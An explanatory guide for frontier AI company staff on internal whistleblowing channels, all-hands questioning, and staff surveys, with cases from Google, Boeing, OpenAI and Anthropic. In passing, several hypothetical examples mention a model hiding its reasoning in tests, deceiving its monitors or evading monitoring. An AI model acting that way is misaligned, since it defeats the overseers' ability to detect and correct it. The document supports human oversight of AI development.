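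In the company survey for the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked which concerns each whistleblowing policy explicitly covers. OpenAI selected four of the five options. It left out the one for misleading communications to outsiders about AI capabilities and "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices", which Anthropic and Meta both selected. Consistent with that answer, the main lists of examples in OpenAI's policy include breaches of the Preparedness Framework and models that produce misleading outputs, but not misleading statements by the company. An appendix for Ireland comes closest, as it mentions attempts to conceal a danger to health or safety.

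OpenAI's employees can still report a misleading statement. The company invites reports of misconduct that it hasn't listed, and deceiving investors or regulators may be illegal. But no line in the policy clearly covers a complaint that an accurate blog post leaves out a bad test result.

AIWI judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations on an earlier version of the policy. It called the new policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company, but found no right of appeal, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone unhappy with the outcome, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders.

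### A formal report at Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as AIWI noted when the published policy first came out. A separate internal policy deals with other misconduct. Employees can file anonymous reports through a platform run by NAVEX, an outside company. Under the original arrangements, the reporter received a password to add evidence and exchange messages later. The report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the reporter didn't trust that officer.

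In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach the policy. Asking informally could help someone who has noticed that a public risk report sounds milder than the internal one but isn't ready to accuse anybody.

It is less clear what happens after someone files a report. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for having independent and qualified investigators, but zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, reporting back within three months and letting people appeal. Employees should therefore ask for a response date when they file, particularly if a release is near. California law, however, entitles some employees to monthly updates on reports of catastrophic danger.

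### How the policies compare

The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawing on international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. It averaged the scores within five groups of criteria, then averaged the group scores.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
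| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The order of the top three means little. Google received a 10 on all four AI safety criteria, but its average for that group is listed as 9. An average of 10 would put it first, with an overall score of about 5.8. OpenAI received a zero for anonymous two-way messaging, even though its policy offers it. Full marks for that would raise its overall score to 5.6.

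The companies differ more in their weaknesses than in their total scores. OpenAI scored 2 out of 10 for protecting people who report that the company has deceived outsiders or disclosed a risk inadequately, while the other three scored 10. Google was the only one to get any credit for an appeal process. But it has not published its policy, so its marks depend heavily on what it told the Future of Life Institute. It described the policy in the survey for the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and reported no changes in 2026.

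Meta also keeps its full policy internal, and was the only company to score any marks for training staff to use the system. It is developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. All reports will go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This may get technical problems to the right people quickly, but it could discourage an employee whose complaint is about one of them. Meta scored zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

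No company scored anything on five criteria:

- monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation
- measuring how well the system works, including the outcomes of reports
- rules on how long to keep reports and when to delete them
- a secure system for documenting cases
- certification by an independent outsider

The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some companies may do these things without saying so. The missing outcome figures matter most for an employee deciding whether to use a channel, because an employee can't tell from a well-written policy whether reports ever change a decision. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year, according to the institute, so disclosure is possible. OpenAI's zero for monitoring seems fair even though the company may carry out a check after 30 to 45 days, because a manager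 who wants to punish someone can wait for the next performance review.

Staff also have to believe what the policy promises. Boeing created an anonymous programme for safety concerns after the 737 MAX crashes, but an inquiry by the US aviation regulator found that employees doubted it was anonymous, as MacLellan reports. Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage staff to speak up but had more to do.

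### Does internal reporting help?

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from outside AI. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the reporting systems of more than 900 public companies and summarised their results in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They had over 1.2 million anonymised records, according to NAVEX, which supplied them. The records concerned matters such as harassment, theft, workplace safety and accounting.

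Stubben and Welch measured how actively each company used its system, partly by the number of reports from employees. They then compared companies whose use differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values are spread.

| Companies with more active systems had | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer pending lawsuits | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Lower total settlements | 8.9% | 20.4% |

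They found no sign that active systems led to more reports to regulators. They think managers use internal reports to fix problems before anyone sues.

The results don't prove this, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less legal trouble, without one causing the other. Stubben and Welch's data give this explanation some support, since companies with weaker governance used their systems less. NAVEX also sells reporting systems, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The study does cast doubt on the common assumption that a company with many reports must have many problems.

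In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson expected hospital nursing units with better leadership to make fewer medication errors, but they recorded more. She attributed this to nurses there being more willing to report mistakes. Likewise, an AI company may receive no safety reports in a year because its staff don't speak up rather than because its models are safe.

People who report a concern internally can be harmed for it even when the report helps the company. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That share could be high because most people report internally first, so it doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going outside the company. The National Whistleblower Center nevertheless advises insiders to avoid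 internal channels in general, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

This advice has a drawback when a release is days away, since a regulator is unlikely to act in time and a manager might. AIWI suggests asking how likely it is that senior management doesn't know about the problem, and whether the report fits with what leaders want. If a bad result never reached the chief executive, an internal report may be enough. If the chief executive has already read it and approved a reassuring statement anyway, leaders will learn little from the same report except that someone objects.

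## Asking hard questions at all-hands meetings

An employee who gets no useful answer in private can ask again at an all-hands meeting, where leaders take questions in front of the whole staff. Colleagues then learn that somebody is worried. They also hear the leader's answer and can later compare it with what the company did.

### Why it matters that everyone hears

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, the onlookers can already see that the emperor is naked. When a boy says so aloud, they learn that everyone else sees it too, as the psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*.

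In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe argues that people need common knowledge whenever each of them wants to act only if others do. He imagines two co-workers at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink, and each would like to go, but only with the other. A co-worker who can't tell whether the other heard stays on the bus, even if both heard. Even one who sees the other look up may stay on, because the other may not have noticed being seen.

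An engineer who would support delaying a launch, but only if others would too, has the same problem. Two hundred people may have read the same worrying test report without any of them knowing whether the others would support a delay. A question asked aloud can fix this in seconds, because everyone hears it and sees that everyone else has heard it. It probably works less well over a video link, where people can't see who is paying attention.

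Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014) describes a game in which people could work alone for a guaranteed profit, or try to work with a partner for a larger one that they got only if the partner made the same choice. More people tried to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or each found out separately. The stakes may be higher for an employee, though, who could be risking a career rather than the profit from a game.

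A single question shows everyone that one person is worried, but they need applause, votes or a second speaker to learn how many others agree.

### Ten employees and one gap

The second person to speak up can matter as much as the first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Its main example is a riot of 100 people, but the model works the same way for a meeting.

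Suppose ten employees are worried about a launch, and each will speak up only after a certain number of the others have. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first employee speaks, the second follows, and eventually all ten have spoken. If the second employee's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would speak, because nobody would be willing to go second.

Let *r* be the share of the group that has spoken and F(*r*) the share whose thresholds are *r* or lower. At the next step, the share that has spoken is F(*r*), so the process stops when F(*r*) = *r*. After one person in ten has spoken, F(0.1) is 0.2 in the original group, so a second person joins in. In the altered group, F(0.1) is 0.1, so no one else speaks.

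| Thresholds | Average threshold | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last group adapts an example from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Its members are the most willing to speak, but they all wait for someone else to start. So a chief executive who hears one complaint or none can't conclude that the rest of the staff are content.

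Real people are less predictable than this, which may help. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes act before reaching their threshold or hold back after reaching it. At one of the noise levels they used, someone in a group of ten who needs one more person to speak first would speak anyway about 12% of the time. After the first person speaks, the altered group has two such people, so there is a 22% chance at each step that at least one of them speaks. They found that a little randomness makes the outcome much less sensitive to a single missing person, especially in large groups. But these results come from simulations, and Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter's original paper didn't test the model on real behaviour either.

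It helps to find a colleague before the meeting who agrees to ask the follow-up question. This fills the gap at threshold 1, because the colleague will speak once one other person has. It also helps if the first speaker has little to lose. Granovetter expected tenured teachers to have lower thresholds for striking than untenured ones. At an AI company, the equivalent is a senior researcher whom competitors want to hire. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best of these researchers have enormous leverage over their employers. A contractor, or someone whose visa depends on the job, is in a much weaker position.

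### Writing the question

A leader who doesn't want to answer a question will usually answer an easier part of it, so a good question is limited to one fact, one decision and one date, and the leader can answer it with yes, no or a number. "Are we doing enough on safety?" names no fact, decision or date, so a leader can respond by listing safety projects for five minutes.

These questions are about an imaginary model that a company plans to launch on 14 May.

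| Question | Likely evasion | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Did the safety panel recommend launching this model on 14 May? | "The panel has been involved at every stage, and we value its advice." | "Was its advice to launch, yes or no?" |
| How many of the serious failures our testers found will remain when we launch on 14 May? | "No model is perfect, and this is our safest yet." | "Is the number zero?" |
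| Will the report we publish on 14 May say that the model hid its reasoning in tests? | "We will be as transparent as we can." | "Is that result in the current draft?" |

The follow-ups are about things that already exist, such as a recommendation or a draft, because it is harder for a leader to answer those by talking about good intentions. If the leader doesn't know, the employee can ask who does and when the staff will get an answer. If the leader has a good reason not to answer in front of everyone, such as an unfixed security flaw, the employee can ask whether the board has seen the result, since answering that reveals nothing about the flaw.

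The facts in the question have to be right, because a leader who can correct a mistake may never have to answer the rest. The employee should also check that everyone at the meeting is allowed to hear those facts. If the test results are restricted, the question can name the report without describing its contents. Sending the question a day early gives leaders more time to prepare an evasive answer, but it also lets them look up any figures it asks for.

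### Google and Project Dragonfly

Leaks have made Google's all-hands meetings, known as TGIF, unusually well documented. Goomics, a comic book by a former employee, describes weekly meetings where anyone could walk up to one of two microphones and ask the chief executive and founders tough questions.

In early August 2018, journalists revealed that Google was secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff had known about it. *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* (Meyer, 2018) reports that as many as 1,400 employees protested. Google told reporters only that it would not discuss "speculation about future plans".

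At the meeting on 16 August, chief executive Sundar Pichai finally addressed the project. He said it had been "in an exploration stage for quite a while now" and that Google was "not close to launching a search product in China", according to The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018). Co-founder Sergey Brin said he had known nothing about it until the press reported it.

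While they spoke, someone in the audience passed their words to a New York Times reporter, who posted them on Twitter. The posts appeared on a large screen in the room. An employee at the microphone swore at the unknown leaker, and some people applauded, according to Business Insider's *Insiders say the press leaks during Google's all-hands meeting backfired*. Brin said he would not discuss the topic further because of the live posts, SiliconANGLE (2018) reported. Business Insider's sources thought the room's sympathy had shifted to management. Everyone had seen how much their colleagues resented the leak, and this common knowledge now hurt the protesters.

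Pichai's answer was still useful because people could check it. The Intercept reported that in July the head of search, Ben Gomes, had told the Dragonfly team to have the product ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". In September, The Intercept (2018) added that employees had been told in late July to make it "launch-ready" within weeks, pending approval from Beijing. These instructions make "exploration stage" much harder to defend than "not close to launching", which Pichai could defend because a trade war had slowed the talks and Google couldn't launch without Beijing's approval.

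The Intercept sent Google 13 further questions, which show how hard it is to write good ones. One asked whether Google's board had ever discussed Dragonfly, which is a good question because the answer is yes or no. But it came at the end of a longer question about why nobody had told Brin, so Google could have answered only the first part. Another asked how the project fitted values such as "don't be evil", which invites a speech. The first asked whether Google was "no longer seeking to imminently launch", so a plain "no" would have been confusing. A better question would have been, "Has anyone told the team to have Dragonfly ready to launch this year?"

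### The 2019 cutback

Google gradually made the meetings less open. By August 2019 it had stopped taking live questions, which it described as fairer, and let employees watch recordings for only a week instead of years, according to a Wired report quoted by The Verge Today. That November, Pichai told staff that TGIF would become monthly and cover "product and business strategy", with questions on the topics under discussion. His email, which GoogleWatchBlog's *Google TGIF* (2019) printed in full, gave three reasons:

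- Some people came for product news and others for answers on other subjects, and the meeting served neither group well.
- There was a "coordinated effort" to share the conversations outside the company after every meeting.
- Only about 25% of employees watched in any given week, compared with 80% a decade earlier.

He promised separate town halls on important workplace issues and said leaders would appear more often at department meetings. According to a Washington Post story carried by NDTV, some employees who opposed what they saw as a crackdown on dissent called the change another obstacle to raising concerns in front of executives.

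Pichai's reasons had some merit. The Dragonfly meeting had shown that a leak could end a discussion, and a question creates little common knowledge if three-quarters of the company never hears it. A small audience is a reason to hold fewer or better meetings, but it doesn't justify limiting employees' questions to topics that management has chosen.

### Anonymous questions, votes and written answers

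Many employees would rather type a question than walk up to a microphone. At Google, employees used a tool called Dory to post questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Leaders usually took the most popular. Voting is an easy way to support a colleague's question, so people who are reluctant to speak up may be willing to do it. The total also shows everyone how many colleagues want an answer, although some who don't vote may want one too.

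In April 2024 Google replaced Dory with Ask, an AI tool that combines similar questions into summaries. Employees can still read the original questions but can vote only on the summaries. Several employees told Business Insider that the summaries were softer than the originals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings*). Google denied this and said the tool reduced repetition. It also said that fewer than 1% of employees had asked a question in 2023 and that participation had since doubled.

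Both sides could be right, because a tool can attract more questions and still make them vaguer. Employees could check for vagueness by comparing the summaries with the original questions and counting how often a number, date or name disappeared. One employee thought the wording made no difference, since executives had been dodging questions for years.

Fully anonymous questions protect people from colleagues as well as managers. In 2017 Google cancelled a town hall on gender issues shortly before it was due to start, after employees' questions leaked and some employees said strangers were harassing them online (Abrams, 2017, *Google CEO Cancels Town Hall on Anti-Diversity Memo*). A company's promise not to retaliate doesn't prevent harassment by strangers. But people who ask anonymously can't object to a poor answer without revealing who they are, so somebody else has to ask the follow-up.

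Written answers make evasion easier to spot, and they reach people who missed the meeting. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a question session that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. A memo the next day said that the government would approve access "customer by customer" and that Altman hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later, The Information reported. Staff could check those details against what happened.

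### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Altman had given staff a blunter answer in March, four days after OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. He told an all-hands meeting that the company doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about how the military uses its technology, according to Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026). He said employees might approve of one military operation and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes it clear to employees at Townhall* quotes a partial transcript seen by CNBC.

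Many employees presumably disliked this answer, but it was clear, and they could base their next question on it. A company that has no say over individual operations still decides which contracts to sign and which safeguards to build in. Altman said he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). An employee could have asked whether the Pentagon could require OpenAI to remove any of those safeguards.

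Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives all-hands talks twice a month, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei says constant communication without "corpo speak" keeps the company's 3,500 employees aligned. Frequent talks give employees more chances to ask hard questions, but a chief executive can speak often and candidly and still not answer a question about a particular model.

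There is very little evidence that all-hands questions change decisions. The argument for them relies mainly on theory, a laboratory game and stories from a few companies. Staff at Google's Dragonfly meeting got an answer that reporters had failed to get, but that doesn't show the meeting altered the project. Open criticism by staff does sometimes seem to work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, Curi reports. But those researchers also argued their case online, so the reversal can't be credited to a question at a meeting. OpenAI says its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology.

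### When a memo works better

All-hands meetings encourage employees to ask questions mainly to impress colleagues, and leaders to answer with lines that get applause. Leaders who expect a leak will also say less, and may be right to. A question that needs a yes-or-no answer or a number leaves less room for performing, but a leader who feels ambushed may become more stubborn. Burris found that managers tend to see people who challenge them as less loyal, and an audience probably makes this worse.

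A memo has room for evidence and doubts, and it lets a leader change course without public embarrassment. It is usually better than a question at an all-hands if the leader hasn't seen the evidence or the question takes more than a minute to explain. A memo can also create common knowledge if it is posted in a channel that the whole company reads and colleagues add their names or comments. If it goes only to the chief executive, colleagues may never learn that anyone objected.

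An employee can start with a memo that asks for a reply by a certain date. If no reply comes by then, the employee can ask at the next all-hands meeting whether the chief executive has read the memo.

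## Using staff surveys to show what employees believe

A survey can show that, say, 40% of staff are worried about a risk, while a question at an all-hands meeting reveals only one worried employee. Leaders can dismiss one critic as anxious or badly informed more easily than they can dismiss hundreds. Employees who learn that others share their worry also have less reason to hide it.

A survey measures only what people believe, though. If one tester has watched a model deceive the people monitoring it and 2,000 other employees haven't, the tester may well be right and the majority wrong. Surveys are best for finding out how far a worry has spread and whether people feel able to raise it. They take weeks, so they can't help someone who objects to a launch that is days away.

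### Designing the survey

People answer more frankly if they trust whoever holds their answers. A human resources department can reach everyone and knows the company well, but it reports to the leaders whom the survey may criticise. An outside firm is more independent, as long as its contract prevents managers from asking for individual answers. The firm also has to stop people from answering twice, which it can do by sending each person a unique link. Anyone who has the list of links may be able to see who said what, so the firm shouldn't share it.

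Survey questions should make either answer easy to give. "Do you agree that we take safety seriously?" invites a yes, partly because people tend to agree with survey statements. A better question asks about something that happened, such as "In the past six months, have you held back a concern about the safety of a model?" The possible answers should include "I had no concern". Without that option, the company will count employees who had no concerns among those who felt free to raise them.

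Removing names doesn't protect people in small teams. For example, a department might have one team of 40 people and one of 6. If the company hides the small team's results but reports that 12 people in the department are worried, including 7 in the large team, anyone can subtract to find that 5 of the 6 people in the small team are worried. The company could avoid this by reporting only the department's total. Written comments are even riskier because a manager may recognise a phrase or an incident. It is safer to publish a summary of their themes.

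The views of the small teams that test unreleased models often matter most, but a survey can't report what six people think without revealing who thinks it. These teams will probably do better with a joint memo or a formal report.

Many employees won't answer a survey. AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business* describes one that the Mitre Corporation sent to 7,000 safety staff at the US aviation regulator, the FAA. About 25% replied, or some 1,750 people, and they described an agency swayed by the finances of the companies it regulates. If 60% of them had reported pressure (an invented figure), that would be 1,050 people. The true share of all 7,000 could then be anywhere from 15%, if none of the people who didn't reply felt pressure, to 90%, if all of them did. Even the lower figure is useful, because 1,050 people are too many to ignore. To narrow the range,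 the company can contact a random sample of the people who didn't reply and try hard to get an answer from each.

Leaders should decide who will see the results before anyone knows what they are. If only executives see them, colleagues learn nothing about each other, and a bad result can quietly disappear. In July 2020 a congressional committee was still asking the FAA for the results of a staff survey from the previous December, Claims Journal (2020) reported. A company could make a commitment like this when it sends out the questions:

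> We will send the results to all staff and the board on 30 June, whatever they are. We will include the exact questions, how many people we asked and how many gave each answer. We will leave out only figures that could identify someone.

If leaders withhold the results, staff can reasonably guess that they were bad. Whether to promise to publish the results outside the company is a harder decision. Publishing lets the public check the company's claims, but employees who own shares may give rosier answers if they think a bad result would lower the share price. A company could publish the answers to a few questions and keep the rest internal.

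### Randomised response

Some employees won't trust any promise of anonymity. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method that gives them some protection even if their boss reads their answers. Each person privately tosses a coin twice, then answers yes or no to whether a statement is true. Anyone who gets two heads responds to "I have never held back a safety concern out of fear." Everyone else responds to the opposite, "I have held back a safety concern out of fear." A yes could therefore come from someone who has held back or from someone who hasn't.

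The company can still estimate how many people held back. Let π be the share who did, *p* the chance of getting the sensitive statement and λ the share who answer yes. Then

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π),

which rearranges to

π = (λ − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

With two coin tosses, *p* is 0.75. If 40% of 200 staff answer yes, the estimated share who have held back a concern is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.30.

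The coins add noise. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is

√(λ(1 − λ) / *n*) / (2*p* − 1) = √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) / 0.5 ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. If the company asked directly and everyone told the truth, the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3 points, and the range would be 24% to 36%. The company would need more than 900 people to get the same precision with the coins.

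But people may not tell the truth when asked directly. If half of those who had held back denied it, a direct question would give about 15%, with a plausible range of 10% to 20%. That range is narrow, but it misses the true figure of about 30%. With 200 staff, the coin method has a smaller typical error than a direct question if more than about a fifth of those who held back would deny it.

The company can trade precision for privacy by changing *p*. These figures assume 200 staff, of whom 30% have held back.

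| Chance of getting the sensitive statement | Standard error | Chance that someone who answers yes has held back |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 points | 39% |
| 75% | 7 points | 56% |
| 90% | 4 points | 79% |
| 100% (a direct question) | 3 points | 100% |

So a yes does reveal something, but nobody can treat it as a confession.

Randomised response is too imprecise to be useful for a small team. With ten people, the standard error in the example would be about 31 points. The method also depends on everyone following the instructions. Someone who has never held back may not want to answer yes when the coins require it, because it feels like an admission. If only 20% answered yes, the formula would give −10%, which is impossible and may mean that people didn't follow the rules. Staff should also use their own coins, since a web page that chooses the statement for them could record which one they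 saw.

### Boeing's 2016 survey

In November 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, it surveyed the employees who checked its planes on the FAA's behalf. More than 520 took part. Boeing asked them about "undue pressure" because they represented the regulator while working for the company that wanted the approval. The results come from the House Transportation Committee and from *From WSJ*, a forum post that reproduces Wall Street Journal reporting.

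| Employees who | Share |
|---|---|
| understood how to report undue pressure | 97% |
| were confident that procedures existed to deal with it | more than 80% |
| believed they had experienced it | 39% |

In the last group, 80% had encountered it more than once, or about 31% of all respondents. In their comments, employees mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles.

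These figures are consistent, because people can know how to report pressure and still be under it. At a hearing in October 2019, after both crashes, a congressman asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, but he talked about the 97% instead. A company can avoid discussing a bad result in this way with almost any survey that asks both whether a problem exists and whether there is a procedure for dealing with it.

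Boeing apparently prepared the presentation of the survey results for all the administrators and FAA representatives on its commercial aircraft programmes, so the people who had complained could see how many others had too. But Congress got the survey from a whistleblower. Boeing had not included it among the documents it gave investigators, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019).

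Boeing also planned some sensible changes. It briefed the leaders of its development programmes, revised its training on undue pressure and added interviews with these employees to its internal audits. It planned to let anyone submit a concern, define undue pressure more clearly and track each case with a new tool. But it didn't expect the new procedure and tool until the second quarter of 2017, and by then the FAA had already certified the MAX, in March. Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft, John Hamilton, later told Congress that the FAA had audited the company's response and agreed with it.

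Boeing's definition of undue pressure ranged from giving people too little time to threatening them over pay or looking for someone else who would approve the work, so the 39% doesn't mean that managers told two in five of these employees to approve something unsafe. Boeing noted that managers and employees disagreed about what counted as undue pressure. A better survey would have asked about each kind of pressure separately.

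Asking the same question a year later was the obvious way to check whether the changes worked. The FAA told Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 that it was investigating possible violations in this system of delegated checks, according to a letter from the House Transportation Committee (2020). Press reports linked both investigations to undue pressure. The investigations are a reason to doubt that Boeing had solved the problem, though they don't prove that the changes failed.

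### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has also used a staff survey for a harder task, judging what a model could do. For its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, which might speed up AI development dangerously. Its usual tests were no longer much help. The model had nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out the abilities of an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6.

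To assess the risk of a catastrophe from automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better tools and three months of work, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. They said the model couldn't manage vague, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low.

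Five of the 16 had first given a different answer, and Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant. It disclosed this in the system card, the technical document it publishes with a model, and said the employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic could say only that 15 people had ended up below 50%.

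The missing answer became known when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in May. METR concluded that the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall risk. Its full *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a more basic problem. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low.

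METR thought the survey's slanted wording might also have led people to understate what the model could do. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a stricter safety level. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Following up with only five people created another bias, because a follow-up like this can only make a model look less capable. People misread questions in both directions, so some of the other 11 may also have had the wrong threshold in mind, but Anthropic never asked them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have avoided the bias by messaging all 16 and publishing both sets of answers.

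METR regarded the small sample as a minor issue. That seems right, since answers from 1,600 people to the same question still couldn't have distinguished a 1% chance from a 49% chance. METR was more worried that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. Anthropic's 16 employees estimated that Claude had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, which suggests they weren't all measuring the same thing.

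Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, had objected soon after the model's release that there was "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure", in a post quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. He didn't expect the model itself to be dangerous. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic probably reached the right conclusion from poor evidence, which is worrying because the next model may be more capable.

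METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and either a "<1% chance" option or a space for any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to say how long people had used the model. Some of the 16 had partly used earlier versions. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the questions and details of the follow-up. It also made no redactions and didn't use its power to veto the review. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block publication.

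According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic replaced its simple thresholds with more specific definitions in its August 2026 risk report. If Anthropic surveys staff about the new thresholds, fewer employees should misunderstand the question. The survey would still need finer answer options and a follow-up that treats all respondents the same way.

### What staff expect and what the public expects

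Anthropic can survey more than 16 people. In August 2026 it asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The results appeared in October.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less (among US adults, only those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
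| Think that by 2030 AI could do four-fifths or more of the work they do now (among US adults, only workers) | 5% | over half |

The two groups disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become, and less about the consequences. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group.

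This is useful evidence of what people inside a frontier AI company believe, and Anthropic published it under its own name. It doesn't show that those beliefs are right. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and employees with shares have a financial reason to be optimistic. It also doesn't show a knowledge gap, because two groups can have the same information and still make different forecasts.

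The comparison would be more useful for safety if Anthropic asked about catastrophic risk and whether staff feel able to object. Sacher and colleagues list four key findings, all about AI's abilities, productivity or jobs. A company could, for example, ask its safety testers, other staff and executives how likely an unreleased model is to evade monitoring. If the testers typically said 30% and the executives 3%, the board should find out whether the executives had seen the test results. They might have seen them and disagreed.

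### A survey that employers don't control

Employees can also answer a survey that their company can't suppress. The whistleblower nonprofit AIWI has invited staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to take an anonymous survey. It asks whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. The main part takes about five minutes and a second part about ten. People can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and has promised to publish a report.

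An open survey has to confirm that respondents work at these companies without identifying them. AIWI recruits through channels where it has some idea who will respond. It also asks about trivial details that only insiders would know, and removes answers that contradict each other. These checks should catch casual impostors, but a former employee could probably pass them.

AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but elsewhere on the same page it says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different things, since AIWI also says it doesn't track IP addresses. Still, a frightened employee would want to know exactly what AIWI records. AIWI advises people to use a personal device and a private network.

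People with a grievance are more likely to take part in the survey, and nobody can calculate a response rate without knowing how many people received the invitation. So the survey could show that certain obstacles exist and describe them in detail, but not what share of OpenAI's staff face them. AIWI says it won't rank companies, which gives employees less reason to make their own company look good, but the report may then not help outsiders decide which company to worry about.

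### The 70% benchmark

Good practice in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of a company's staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The evidence the institute gathered for the July 2026 edition includes no such survey from any of the nine companies.

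Companies may run these surveys without publishing the results. But Anthropic, at least, has shown that it can publish staff surveys. Besides the comparison with the public, it has published one in which employees reported using Claude for 60% of their work and getting a 50% boost in productivity.

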